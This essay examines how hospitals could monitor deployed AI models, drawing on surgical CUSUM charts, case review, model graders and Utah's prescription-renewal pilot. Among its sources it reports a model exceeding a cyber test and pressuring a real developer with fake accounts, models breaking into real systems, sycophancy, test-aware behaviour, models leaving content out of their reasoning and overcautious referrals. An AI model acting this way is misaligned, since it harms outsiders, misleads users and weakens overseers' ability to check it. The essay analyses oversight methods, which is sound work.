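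cases until the chart catches a doubling ≈ (h − 1 + e^(−h)) / 0.00378

cases between false alarms ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / 0.00302

| | h = 4.5 | h = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases until the chart catches a doubling | 930 | 2,400 |
| Surgeon with 200 cases a year | nearly 5 years | 12 years |
| Model with 10,000 cases a day | just over 2 hours | under 6 hours |
| Cases between false alarms | 28,000 | 7.3 million |
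| Surgeon with 200 cases a year | 140 years | 36,000 years |
| Model with 10,000 cases a day | 3 days | 2 years |
| Extra failures before the signal | 9 | 23 |

The approximation ignores how far the last failure carries the sum past the threshold, so the true waits are somewhat longer.

A threshold that suits a surgeon would give the model's supervisors a false alarm every three days, and they would soon stop taking alarms seriously. Raising the threshold, h, would add little delay in detecting a real change, because the delay grows roughly in proportion to h while the interval between false alarms grows exponentially. Raising it is impractical for a surgeon because nobody can wait 12 years for an alarm.

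At a given threshold, however, the chart signals after the same number of failures whether they take five years or two hours, so the model's speed does not by itself spare any patients. A fast signal lets the hospital act before thousands more cases go through, provided somebody on duty has the authority to switch the model off.

Averages over the whole hospital can also hide a local fault. If the 10,000 daily cases come equally from 100 wards, the hospital can run a chart for each ward at h = 10 and expect only one false alarm every two years across all the charts. But a doubling on a single ward would take 24 days to detect.

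### Late outcomes, shifting patients and new versions

The table assumes that the hospital learns each outcome immediately. Steiner and colleagues had to wait 30 days before they knew whether to count a patient as a death. In that time, a surgeon with 200 cases a year treats about 16 more patients, while the model handles 300,000 more cases. At the doubled failure rate, nearly 3,000 extra cases go wrong before the first outcome is known.

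For much of what language models do, nobody learns the outcome. Hospitals, for example, do not routinely find out whether each discharge letter was right. Doctors can check a sample, but then the chart is updated only as fast as they check. At 20 letters a day, 930 cases take more than six weeks. The hospital could instead track how often clinicians edit the drafts, which it knows the same day. That figure is hard to interpret, though, because edits will also become rarer if busy doctors stop checking.

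A change in the patients can also make the chart signal. Suppose the hospital extends the model to a department with more complicated patients, and the normal failure rate rises from 1% to 1.5%. Even with h = 10, the chart will signal after about a day, although the model is no worse than before. Surgeons' charts avoid this by using risk scores that researchers developed over many years. For discharge letters, a hospital would have to work out for itself how the expected error rate depends on factors such as the number of medicines or the length of the stay.

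Comparison is also harder with AI models. The regulator could compare each trust with about 160 others. A funnel plot of hospitals that rent the same model version would reveal a badly written local instruction, but not a flaw in the model they all share. Comparing different models would avoid that problem, but only a few companies make the leading ones.

Updates can leave too little time to measure how well a version of a model normally performs. Steiner and colleagues estimated normal performance from two years of data, covering 2,218 operations and 143 deaths. Measuring a 1% failure rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 cases with known outcomes. The model can handle that many in a day, which is enough if outcomes are known immediately. If people can check only 20 outcomes a day, it takes about 16 months, and the developer may well have replaced the version by then.

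The hospital could keep the old version's baseline, so that the chart tests whether the new version is worse. This seems the better choice, whether or not an update should need fresh approval. If the baseline reset with every release, ten small declines in a row would go unnoticed. Steiner and colleagues criticise an earlier surgical chart for a similar weakness. But the old baseline becomes too lenient once a version brings a real improvement. For this reason, Steiner and colleagues ran a second chart to detect improvements, so that they would know when to estimate the baseline again.

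### When deployed models changed suddenly

Over two days, 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, more flattering. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that users found it praised virtually any idea and even supported outright delusions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

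OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that, before release, the model did well on most automated tests and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific release test for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and went ahead with the release. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

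Five days from release to full reversal is very fast by medical standards. A faster chart might not have helped, though. People often approve of flattery, so a CUSUM chart of thumbs-down ratings could well have shown an improvement.

In August 2025 some of Anthropic's models got worse for a different reason: faults in the infrastructure that ran them. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) quotes the company's dates for two bugs. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and the other affected some requests to two models from 26 August to 5 September.

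InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that users had been complaining of poor or inconsistent answers, but at first this looked like normal variation. According to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had found the causes and put a fix in place for each. A hospital that had insisted on staying with one dated version might have had no protection, because a version number does not cover the machines that run the model.

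An overall chart misses a bug that affects only a small share of requests. Suppose a bug hits 1% of requests and raises their failure rate from 1% to 10%. The overall rate rises only to 1.09%. At 10,000 requests a day, that means nine extra failures, but the chart's running sum would still tend to fall. Separate charts for each server type would have a much better chance of detecting the bug, if the developer tells the hospital which servers handled which requests.

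Two earlier changes to Claude Code lasted longer than the word limit of April 2026. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before answering, because some users were waiting too long. In internal tests, results had been only slightly worse on most tasks. Users soon complained that the assistant seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April, after 34 days, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. A bug in how the software stored past work went out on 26 March, and engineers fixed it on 10 April.

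Anthropic could not at first reproduce the problems through its own tests or its staff's daily use. InfoQ (2026) gives three reasons: staff were using different builds from the public, the storage bug appeared only in stale sessions, and the tests were too narrow.

Stella Laurenzo, an outsider, had better data. She analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the assistant had shifted from researching a problem before editing code to editing straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her analysis, but InfoQ considers the symptoms a close match. Counting actions in this way does not require anyone to judge whether an answer was right. A hospital could likewise track how often its model looks up the medication record before writing a letter, and a sudden drop would be reason enough to read some letters.

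Anthropic has since promised more gradual releases. During such a release, the old and new versions handle similar cases at the same time, so each can serve as the other's comparison group. OpenAI's trial users were such a group, so the method still depends on measuring the right thing.

### What NIST found missing

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring in 2025, with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), by Rao, Keller and colleagues, reported the results in March 2026. It collects practitioners' views and does not measure how many organisations monitor well or badly, so it shows which problems exist but not how common each one is.

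Several of the gaps are in things a CUSUM needs. Workshop participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted thresholds at which a deviation would trigger a review. Correct answers to compare with are often late, expensive or unavailable. Logs are scattered across the infrastructure, and neither the developer nor the company hosting the model has a complete view. User feedback is a weak substitute, and one participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

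Participants also found it unclear what the plan is once monitoring detects an anomaly, and better statistics will not solve that. Lifelong monitoring of clinical AI is now recommended in the UK, and it too will need someone with a duty to respond.

Rao and colleagues call information sharing between organisations immature. Companies have little incentive to report incidents, and much of the relevant information is proprietary. In *Position*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue that governments should collect monitoring data and link information on how people use AI systems with information on incidents and effects. A shared register could do for hospitals some of what the heart surgery register did for Bristol. If error rates rose in every hospital on the day a developer released an update, the register would show the jump.

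*New Report*, NIST's summary of the findings, describes how often to monitor as an open question. For outcomes, setting the interval in cases makes more sense than setting it in months, because a quarterly review that covers 50 operations by a surgeon would cover about 900,000 cases handled by the model.

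## Reviewing individual cases after the event

A chart can show that results have got worse, but someone has to read the cases to find out why. Hospitals also review cases that no chart flagged, such as unexpected deaths. They mostly use one of three methods.

In a *morbidity and mortality conference*, a department discusses its own complications and deaths, often once a month.

1. A small committee picks the cases and checks the facts against the notes.
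2. A doctor who treated the patient presents the case in the order it happened.
3. Colleagues ask questions and say what they would have done.
4. The meeting agrees on what went wrong, if anything, and somebody takes on the job of changing it.

*Structured judgement review* is the Royal College of Physicians' method for hospital deaths.

1. A trained reviewer reads the record and divides it into phases, such as the first 24 hours and end-of-life care.
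2. For each phase, the reviewer writes down an explicit judgement ("antibiotics two hours late, poor care") and gives a score from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent).
3. The reviewer scores the care as a whole.
4. If that score is poor, a second reviewer looks at the case and considers whether better care could have prevented the death.

*Root cause analysis* came to hospitals from engineering. A team spends weeks on one serious incident.

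1. The team builds a timeline from records and interviews.
2. It marks the points where care went wrong.
3. At each point it asks why, and then asks why again of each answer, until it reaches something the hospital can change. A nurse gave the wrong drug because two ampoules looked alike, and they looked alike because the pharmacy had changed supplier.
4. It recommends changes, and the hospital checks that they happen.

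In each method, experts judge whether care was good enough. They often also judge whether the patient would have done better if somebody had acted differently, but nobody can check that second judgement.

### How far reviewers agree

Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer tested reviewers' judgements of whether deaths were preventable in *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001). Fourteen trained specialists in internal medicine carried out 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals. They rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6% as probably or definitely preventable. But reviewers of the same death often disagreed. Their reliability was 0.34, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

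Unreliable reviewers tend to overcount rare events. Suppose 3 deaths in 100 are preventable, and a reviewer recognises all 3 but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 97. The reviewer will flag about 8 deaths, 5 of which were not preventable. After adjusting for variation in the ratings and for how long patients were likely to live anyway, Hayward and Hofer concluded that only 0.5% of the patients would have lived another three months in good cognitive health with optimal care.

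A 2001 critique from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) objected that the 0.5% came from judgements about only seven patients, and that the researchers had not assigned repeat reviews at random. The small number of patients is a good reason to distrust the 0.5%, but it does not account for the disagreement between reviewers. Averages over many reviews may be more dependable than single verdicts. A later meta-analysis of eight studies, summarised by the US patient safety site PSNet, estimated that 3.1% of 12,503 deaths were preventable.

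In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthetists reviewed 48 reports of mishaps and agreed more often than chance would predict on whether the care was appropriate and whether human error contributed. But this is a low standard, which a reliability of 0.34 also meets.

Reviewers who agree with each other can also share a bias. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had injured a patient. For each case they wrote a twin that changed only the outcome, making a temporary injury permanent or a permanent one temporary. They divided the cases at random into two sets and gave them to 112 anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study. The share of ratings of "appropriate" fell by 31 percentage points when the injury changed from temporary to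 permanent, and rose by 28 points when it changed from permanent to temporary. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome may not help much. Baron and Hershey (1988) asked participants to rate medical decisions and gambles, and made sure they understood that they had all the information the decision-maker had. Participants still rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good, even though those who were asked said outcomes should not count.

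A reviewer of hospital deaths always knows the outcome. So does everyone at a morbidity and mortality conference, where few of the cases discussed ended well.

### Replaying a model's case

The transcript, meaning the log of the case and any reasoning the model wrote out, is the equivalent of the patient's notes. Parts of each review method also apply to transcripts.

The morbidity and mortality conference transfers least well to deployed models. The model has no memory of the case, so the clinician who signed the letter and the engineer who maintains the software would have to present the case. As with audit, the discussion improves later letters only if the deployer or developer changes something as a result.

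Structured judgement review fits better. Its phases could be what the model received, what it looked up, what it wrote and what the clinician did with the result. The outcome is also easy to hide from reviewers, because the transcript ends when the letter is finished, perhaps weeks before the patient comes to harm. A hospital could give reviewers a mix of harmful letters and letters after which nothing went wrong, without telling them which were which.

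In root cause analysis of a model's error, the log supplies most of the timeline, without the omissions that fear of punishment can cause in a clinician's account. The largest gain is in finding the cause, because the team can replay the case many times with one fact changed and see whether the error goes away.

Suppose an elderly patient starts taking apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, while in hospital. The model's discharge letter tells the GP to restart the patient's ibuprofen. The two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding, and the patient has a serious bleed. The review team notices that the model had retrieved an outdated local guideline and suspects that this was the cause. It also notices that the doctors had recorded the apixaban only in a ward-round entry and not in the list of medicines. It runs three versions of the case 200 times each:

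| Version of the case | Letters that restart ibuprofen |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62 (31%) |
| Current guideline in place of the old one | 58 (29%) |
| Apixaban added to the list of medicines | 4 (2%) |

Chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 9 percentage points between two sets of 200 runs, so there is no sign that the guideline mattered, though the missing entry in the list clearly mattered. A committee that had read only the transcript might well have updated the guideline and closed the case.

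The 31% error rate in the unchanged runs means that the harmful letter was not a fluke, and that other patients with the same gap in their records are probably at risk. The team can search the logs for those patients. If the error had appeared in only 1 run out of 200, the team would have had much less reason to think that something particular to this case caused it.

Changing one fact at a time can miss a cause. If the outdated guideline and the missing entry were each enough to produce the error, correcting only one would not remove the error, so the team would have to correct both. Replay is also harder when the model can order tests or send messages, because the team has to build a simulated hospital for it to act in. The model may behave differently if it detects that the hospital is simulated.

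Investigators ran into this problem in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network, but the model also had internet access. In 9 of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

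*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute rebuilt the test as a simulation and ran it again with variations. As in the original incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

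Anthropic carried out its own review. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a news report, both reviews found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but the two expert teams disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved or because the models had recognised the test. Full transcripts and repeated runs were not enough for them to agree on the cause.

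### A model's stated reasons

At a morbidity and mortality conference, colleagues can ask the surgeon why she did not call for help sooner. Her answer may be incomplete or self-serving, and Baron and Hershey's study shows that people do not always know what sways their judgement. But because she was there, she may remember something that is not in the notes, such as a phone call that nobody returned.

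A reviewer can ask a model the same sort of question, but the model answers by writing new text based on the transcript. The answer can sound convincing even if it has little to do with how the model arrived at the letter.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because it can affect the answer. But it may not include everything that affected the answer.

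Written reasoning may also be getting less useful as a record. In March 2026 OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor, but warned that this might not last. AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a summary of AISI's results on reasoning by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, recent models can solve harder problems than earlier ones without writing down any working, and they are better at leaving something out of their reasoning when told to. The second result comes from tests with explicit instructions, so it does not show how often models do this in normal use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some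 of the properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Better initial training helps models solve problems without written reasoning, and later stages of training can give them more control over what they write. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

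A hospital should still store the model's reasoning, because it suggests what to test. Suppose the model wrote that it was restarting ibuprofen because the patient's pain was poorly controlled. The team can delete the notes about pain and rerun the case several times. If the model makes the error just as often without them, the pain probably did not cause it.

### Models as graders

Detailed review is slow. If a model writes 10,000 letters a day and a doctor needs ten minutes to check one, checking them all would take more than 200 full-time doctors. Hospitals can have people review a sample and the cases that went wrong, but any wider search has to rely on software.

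Anthropic faced this problem after learning that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests by an outside partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed these, which would have taken a person about 450 working years at five minutes each. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. But Claude was reviewing the work of other Claude models, and it could have missed a fifth incident because of a blind spot they shared.

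In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) tested how well models grade clinical work. They collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers written by clinicians and AI models. They used some of these scores to train a grader called PrecepTron, which is small enough for a hospital to run on its own hardware, so patient data need not leave the building. For each task, they trained it on just 2 to 46 cases and tested it on others. The table shows how often two physicians gave an answer nearly the same score, and how often a model's score was that close to the physicians' score.

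| Task | Two physicians | Best general model | PrecepTron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing difficult published cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) | 92% |
| Diagnosing emergency patients | 88% | 91% (Claude) | at least 88% |
| Writing consultation notes | 77% | 82% (Claude) | at least 77% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, on a 19-point scale | 67% | 68% (Gemini) | 61% |
| Deciding on treatment and next steps | 95% | 84% (Claude) | below 95% |

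The general models graded using only the published scoring rules, and none matched the physicians on every task. On the 19-point scale, GPT-5 came close to the physicians' scores only 30% of the time, and Claude only 28%. Gemini graded the same answers 17 percentage points higher than Claude on average, so a hospital could make its model look much better or worse by changing the grader.

PrecepTron learns the preferences of the physicians who trained it, including their mistakes. If those physicians knew how each case had ended, it would probably learn their hindsight bias too. A hospital can check for this by repeating Caplan's experiment on PrecepTron, showing it the same transcripts with good and bad outcomes and comparing the scores.

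The scoring rules can also be too generous. GPT-5 read about 40 words of each of the difficult published cases and included the right diagnosis in a list of ten for 42% of them. Buckley and colleagues suspect that the rules reward good guesses. Even a grader that agreed perfectly with physicians would reward those guesses.

Model graders can also fail to flag difficult cases. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians and nine models marked short answers to medical questions as correct or incorrect, and could abstain if they did not know enough to judge. The best model agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as well as an individual physician did (0.694 against 0.709, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Physicians abstained more often on questions they found hard, but seven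 of the nine models abstained in about 0.5% of cases or fewer, and two of the strongest never did. A hospital that wants difficult cases passed to a doctor therefore cannot rely on a model grader's abstentions to identify them.

The evidence on whether models favour their own work is mixed. Philipp and colleagues found that four of the five models they tested rated their own answers more favourably than unrelated models did. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic preference of this kind in GPT-5, Claude and Gemini on four of their tasks. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the models also preferred their own output to better work by people. Detailed scoring rules may leave less room for this bias than an open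 question about which report is better, which would be a reason for a hospital to give its graders specific criteria. The risk of bias would also be a reason to use a grader from a different company.

### When graders share errors

A grader from a different company may still make the same mistakes as the model it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Today's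 models are more accurate than those in either study, so if the pattern has held, their errors may be even more alike.

Kim and colleagues also had some of the models grade others, using the grader's own answers as the answer key. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake.

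Suppose 200 of the day's 10,000 letters contain a serious error, and each grader misses 20 of the 200. If the graders' errors are independent, a second grader will miss only 2 of the 20 that the first missed. Now suppose instead that every grader misses the same 15 errors, perhaps because they all misread the same abbreviation, and that each also misses 5 of the other 185 at random.

| Graders reading every letter | Errors missed, independent graders | Errors missed, shared blind spot |
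|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | about 15 |
| 3 | 0.2 | about 15 |

When tested one at a time, the graders look equally good whether or not they share a blind spot. If they do share one, the second grader catches 5 more errors instead of 18, and the third catches almost none. The graders will also agree with each other more often, which a hospital could easily mistake for a sign that they are right.

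To find a blind spot like this, people have to read some of the letters that the graders passed. Doctors share errors with each other too, as Bristol showed, but they probably share fewer with a language model than another language model does. With 15 bad letters among the roughly 9,800 that passed, doctors would have to check about 2,000 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At ten minutes a letter, that would take more than 300 hours.

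A test that takes less work is to plant known errors in copies of real letters and count how many the graders catch. This covers only the kinds of error somebody has thought of, so the hospital should add a new kind whenever a patient or a GP reports a mistake the graders missed.

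## Supervised practice and stepwise autonomy

Case review finds mistakes after they have reached the patient. Senior colleagues also check junior doctors' work to catch mistakes earlier, and they relax the checks as the juniors prove competent. Utah is now trying the same approach with AI systems that renew prescriptions.

### How trainees earn independence

Medical schools and training hospitals increasingly organise this process around entrustable professional activities, which Olle ten Cate introduced in *Entrustability of professional activities and competency-based training* (2005). An entrustable activity is a piece of work that a supervisor can hand over as a whole, such as discharging a patient. For each activity, the trainee moves through five levels.

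1. The trainee watches.
2. The trainee does the work with the supervisor in the room.
3. The trainee works alone, and the supervisor can come quickly if called.
4. The trainee works without supervision, though someone may check afterwards.
5. The trainee supervises others.

A trainee can be at level 4 for discharging patients and level 2 for inserting a chest drain. Several supervisors usually watch the trainee do the activity with different patients and write short assessments, and a committee or senior doctor then decides whether to move the trainee up a level.

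Supervisors may watch a trainee handle twenty discharges and then trust them with hundreds more. Twenty good discharges alone are weak evidence, so supervisors also consider what the trainee is like. Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues, in *Point-of-care assessment of medical trainee competence for independent clinical work* (2008), found that supervisors look for knowledge and skill, awareness of one's limits, conscientiousness and truthfulness. A trainee who knows when to phone for help can be fairly safe even with a kind of patient nobody has watched them treat.

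A hospital can measure a model's skill by checking a sample of its work. It is harder to assume that the model is aware of its limits, since two of the strongest models that Philipp and colleagues tested as graders never abstained from a question. A supervisor also cannot assume that a model is conscientious, because it may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### Supervision in psychotherapy

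In psychotherapy, "clinical supervision" means that a therapist, however experienced, regularly discusses cases with another therapist who does not treat those clients and usually has not seen the sessions. The supervisor helps the therapist notice what is hard to see from inside the relationship, such as having started to agree with everything a client says, but does not approve each decision. Supervision normally continues throughout a therapist's career, whereas a trainee doctor's supervision tapers off.

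*Alignment Plausibility* (July 2026) applies this kind of supervision to AI models. Such supervision could help catch problems that build up slowly. For example, a model that talks to a lonely patient every night might become a little more agreeable each week without ever writing a reply bad enough to fail an audit. Someone who read a month of the conversations would be more likely to notice the change.

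A model's supervisor can read the full transcript, while a therapist's supervisor may have to rely on the therapist's memory of the session. But the supervisor's advice will not carry over to the model's later sessions unless the deployer stores it or turns it into an instruction. If the supervisor is also a model, it may have the same blind spots.

### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

The company Doctronic runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service. Since January 2026, its AI has handled Utah residents' requests to renew prescriptions, for $4 each. State law normally reserves this task for licensed professionals, but a 2024 law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy waive rules temporarily so that companies can test AI products.

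The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the rules. The parties signed it in October 2025, although its title still calls it a draft. A request goes through five steps.

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The software looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription network. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician.
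3. The AI asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
4. The AI applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.
5. The pharmacist can see that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It may renew only drugs on an approved list of about 190. According to a 6 May memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), the list excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not strict, because the list includes the blood thinner apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone, and the office proposes in the same memo that Doctronic have recent laboratory results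 on file for patients taking either.

The agreement widens the AI's permission in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month, and the cases the AI passed on are analysed quarterly. Doctronic must report measures including how often physicians agree with the AI, but the agreement's list of benchmarks sets no threshold for any of them.

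Some published accounts of these phases differ from the signed agreement. Mondaq's *The chatbot will see you now* and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) both report that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, but the agreement counts 250 patients across all drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the second phase samples only 10% of cases, but the agreement requires a review of every case in that phase.

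The approved list sorts drugs into at least nine classes, so counting 250 patients per class would require at least 2,250 reviews before the AI could issue anything on its own. If the 250 are counted across all classes, the average drug comes up only once or twice, because the list has about 190 drugs, and some may not come up at all.

### First results

In May, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. When it recommended renewal, the reviewing physician agreed 91% of the time and otherwise wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases. Either the first or the second physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI had recommended it. Physicians considered 31% of the AI's referrals overly cautious.

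The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the company was marking its own product. The Office has since started an independent review.

The 97% is also a weaker result than it seems, because a second review of only the disputed cases can raise agreement but never lower it. If the first physician accepts 91 of 100 recommended renewals and queries 9, and the second accepts 6 of those 9, the agreement rate is 97%. If the second physician had also reviewed the other 91 and queried them at the same 9% rate, both physicians would have accepted only about 83. The agreement rate would then be 97% if one physician's approval were enough, or about 83% if both had to approve. Nonalgorithmic reports that Doctronic has publicly cited the 97%.

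A fairer comparison is how often physicians agree with each other. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding, the physician could not know that the patient had them. Independent reviewers would need to interview some patients again from the start.

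The disagreements so far seem mild. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status note from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents and rates the disputed cases between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". However, testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

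It is better for a new system to be too cautious than not cautious enough, and a supervisor would say the same of a new doctor who phones for help too often. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the Office as saying it is not rushing to reduce the system's overcaution. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. If it does, the earlier reviews will describe a more cautious system than the one patients then use, and decisions on borderline cases are the most likely to change.

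Seven months in, the pilot was still in phase one. According to company data relayed by Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. This is about a quarter, well below the 72% reported in the first results. The two figures cover different periods and probably count different things. The 72% may leave out people who gave up or failed the identity check.

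### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. On clinical grounds, they argued that a renewal is a fresh decision, in which a doctor checks for side effects and new drug interactions and considers whether the dose still suits the patient. A patient who keeps renewing without such a check may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

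The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the Office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They added that phase two would begin only if phase one had shown consistent safety. The board could not overrule them because its role is advisory.

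The reply answers the board's worry about phase one much better than the one about phases two and three, when the AI's renewals will go to pharmacies before any physician sees them. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills, and that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor. The Office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

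The Office's May memo addressed part of the board's clinical argument. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not their kidney function, blood pressure or a new diagnosis in a doctor's notes. The Office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the patient's health record or arrange a video visit, but rejected the idea, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might lose access. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and note the reason if they decline both.

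The memo defends this by arguing that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. Doctors covering for a colleague approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. The comparison is reasonable, but the memo concedes that a full record matters most for long-term illness, which is the pilot's main use.

The memo also proposed stricter rules for several drugs. It recommended that Doctronic stop renewing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythm, and that patients on apixaban answer questions about bleeding and about painkillers such as ibuprofen before each renewal, and see a physician after about 90 days. The state's slides for the board later listed one drug as removed. These changes came from pharmacists and doctors who read the list and knew which drugs were dangerous, not from a serious incident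 in phase one.

### How much 250 clean cases can show

Suppose physicians check 250 renewals and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^250. The highest rate that would still produce a clean run at least 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which is roughly p = 3/n. For 250 cases it is 1.2%. A system that made a serious error in one renewal out of every 100 could therefore pass phase one without a blemish, and would do so about 8% of the time.

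| Cases in a row without a serious error | Highest true error rate still plausible (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Doctronic completed fewer than 600 renewals in the first nine months. At that pace, it would need more than 37 years to reach 30,000. It could get there much sooner if the service grows, but most of those renewals would then come in phase three, when physicians read only 5–10% of them. At that rate, physicians would have read 30,000 renewals only after the AI had issued between 300,000 and 600,000.

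The bound is also much weaker for any single group. If 10 of the first 250 patients take a blood thinner and all 10 renewals are fine, the true error rate for these patients could still be as high as 26%. The state could deal with this by setting a separate number of reviews for each high-risk drug, which it already does if the accounts that describe a count per class are correct.

Trainee doctors aren't tested on 30,000 cases either. Their supervisors accept a small number of observations because they already know a good deal about people who have been through medical school, including roughly how they fail. They have much less experience of this kind with models. A fault in the AI also affects everyone who uses the service, whereas a trainee's undetected bad habit affects only that trainee's patients.

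### The later pilots

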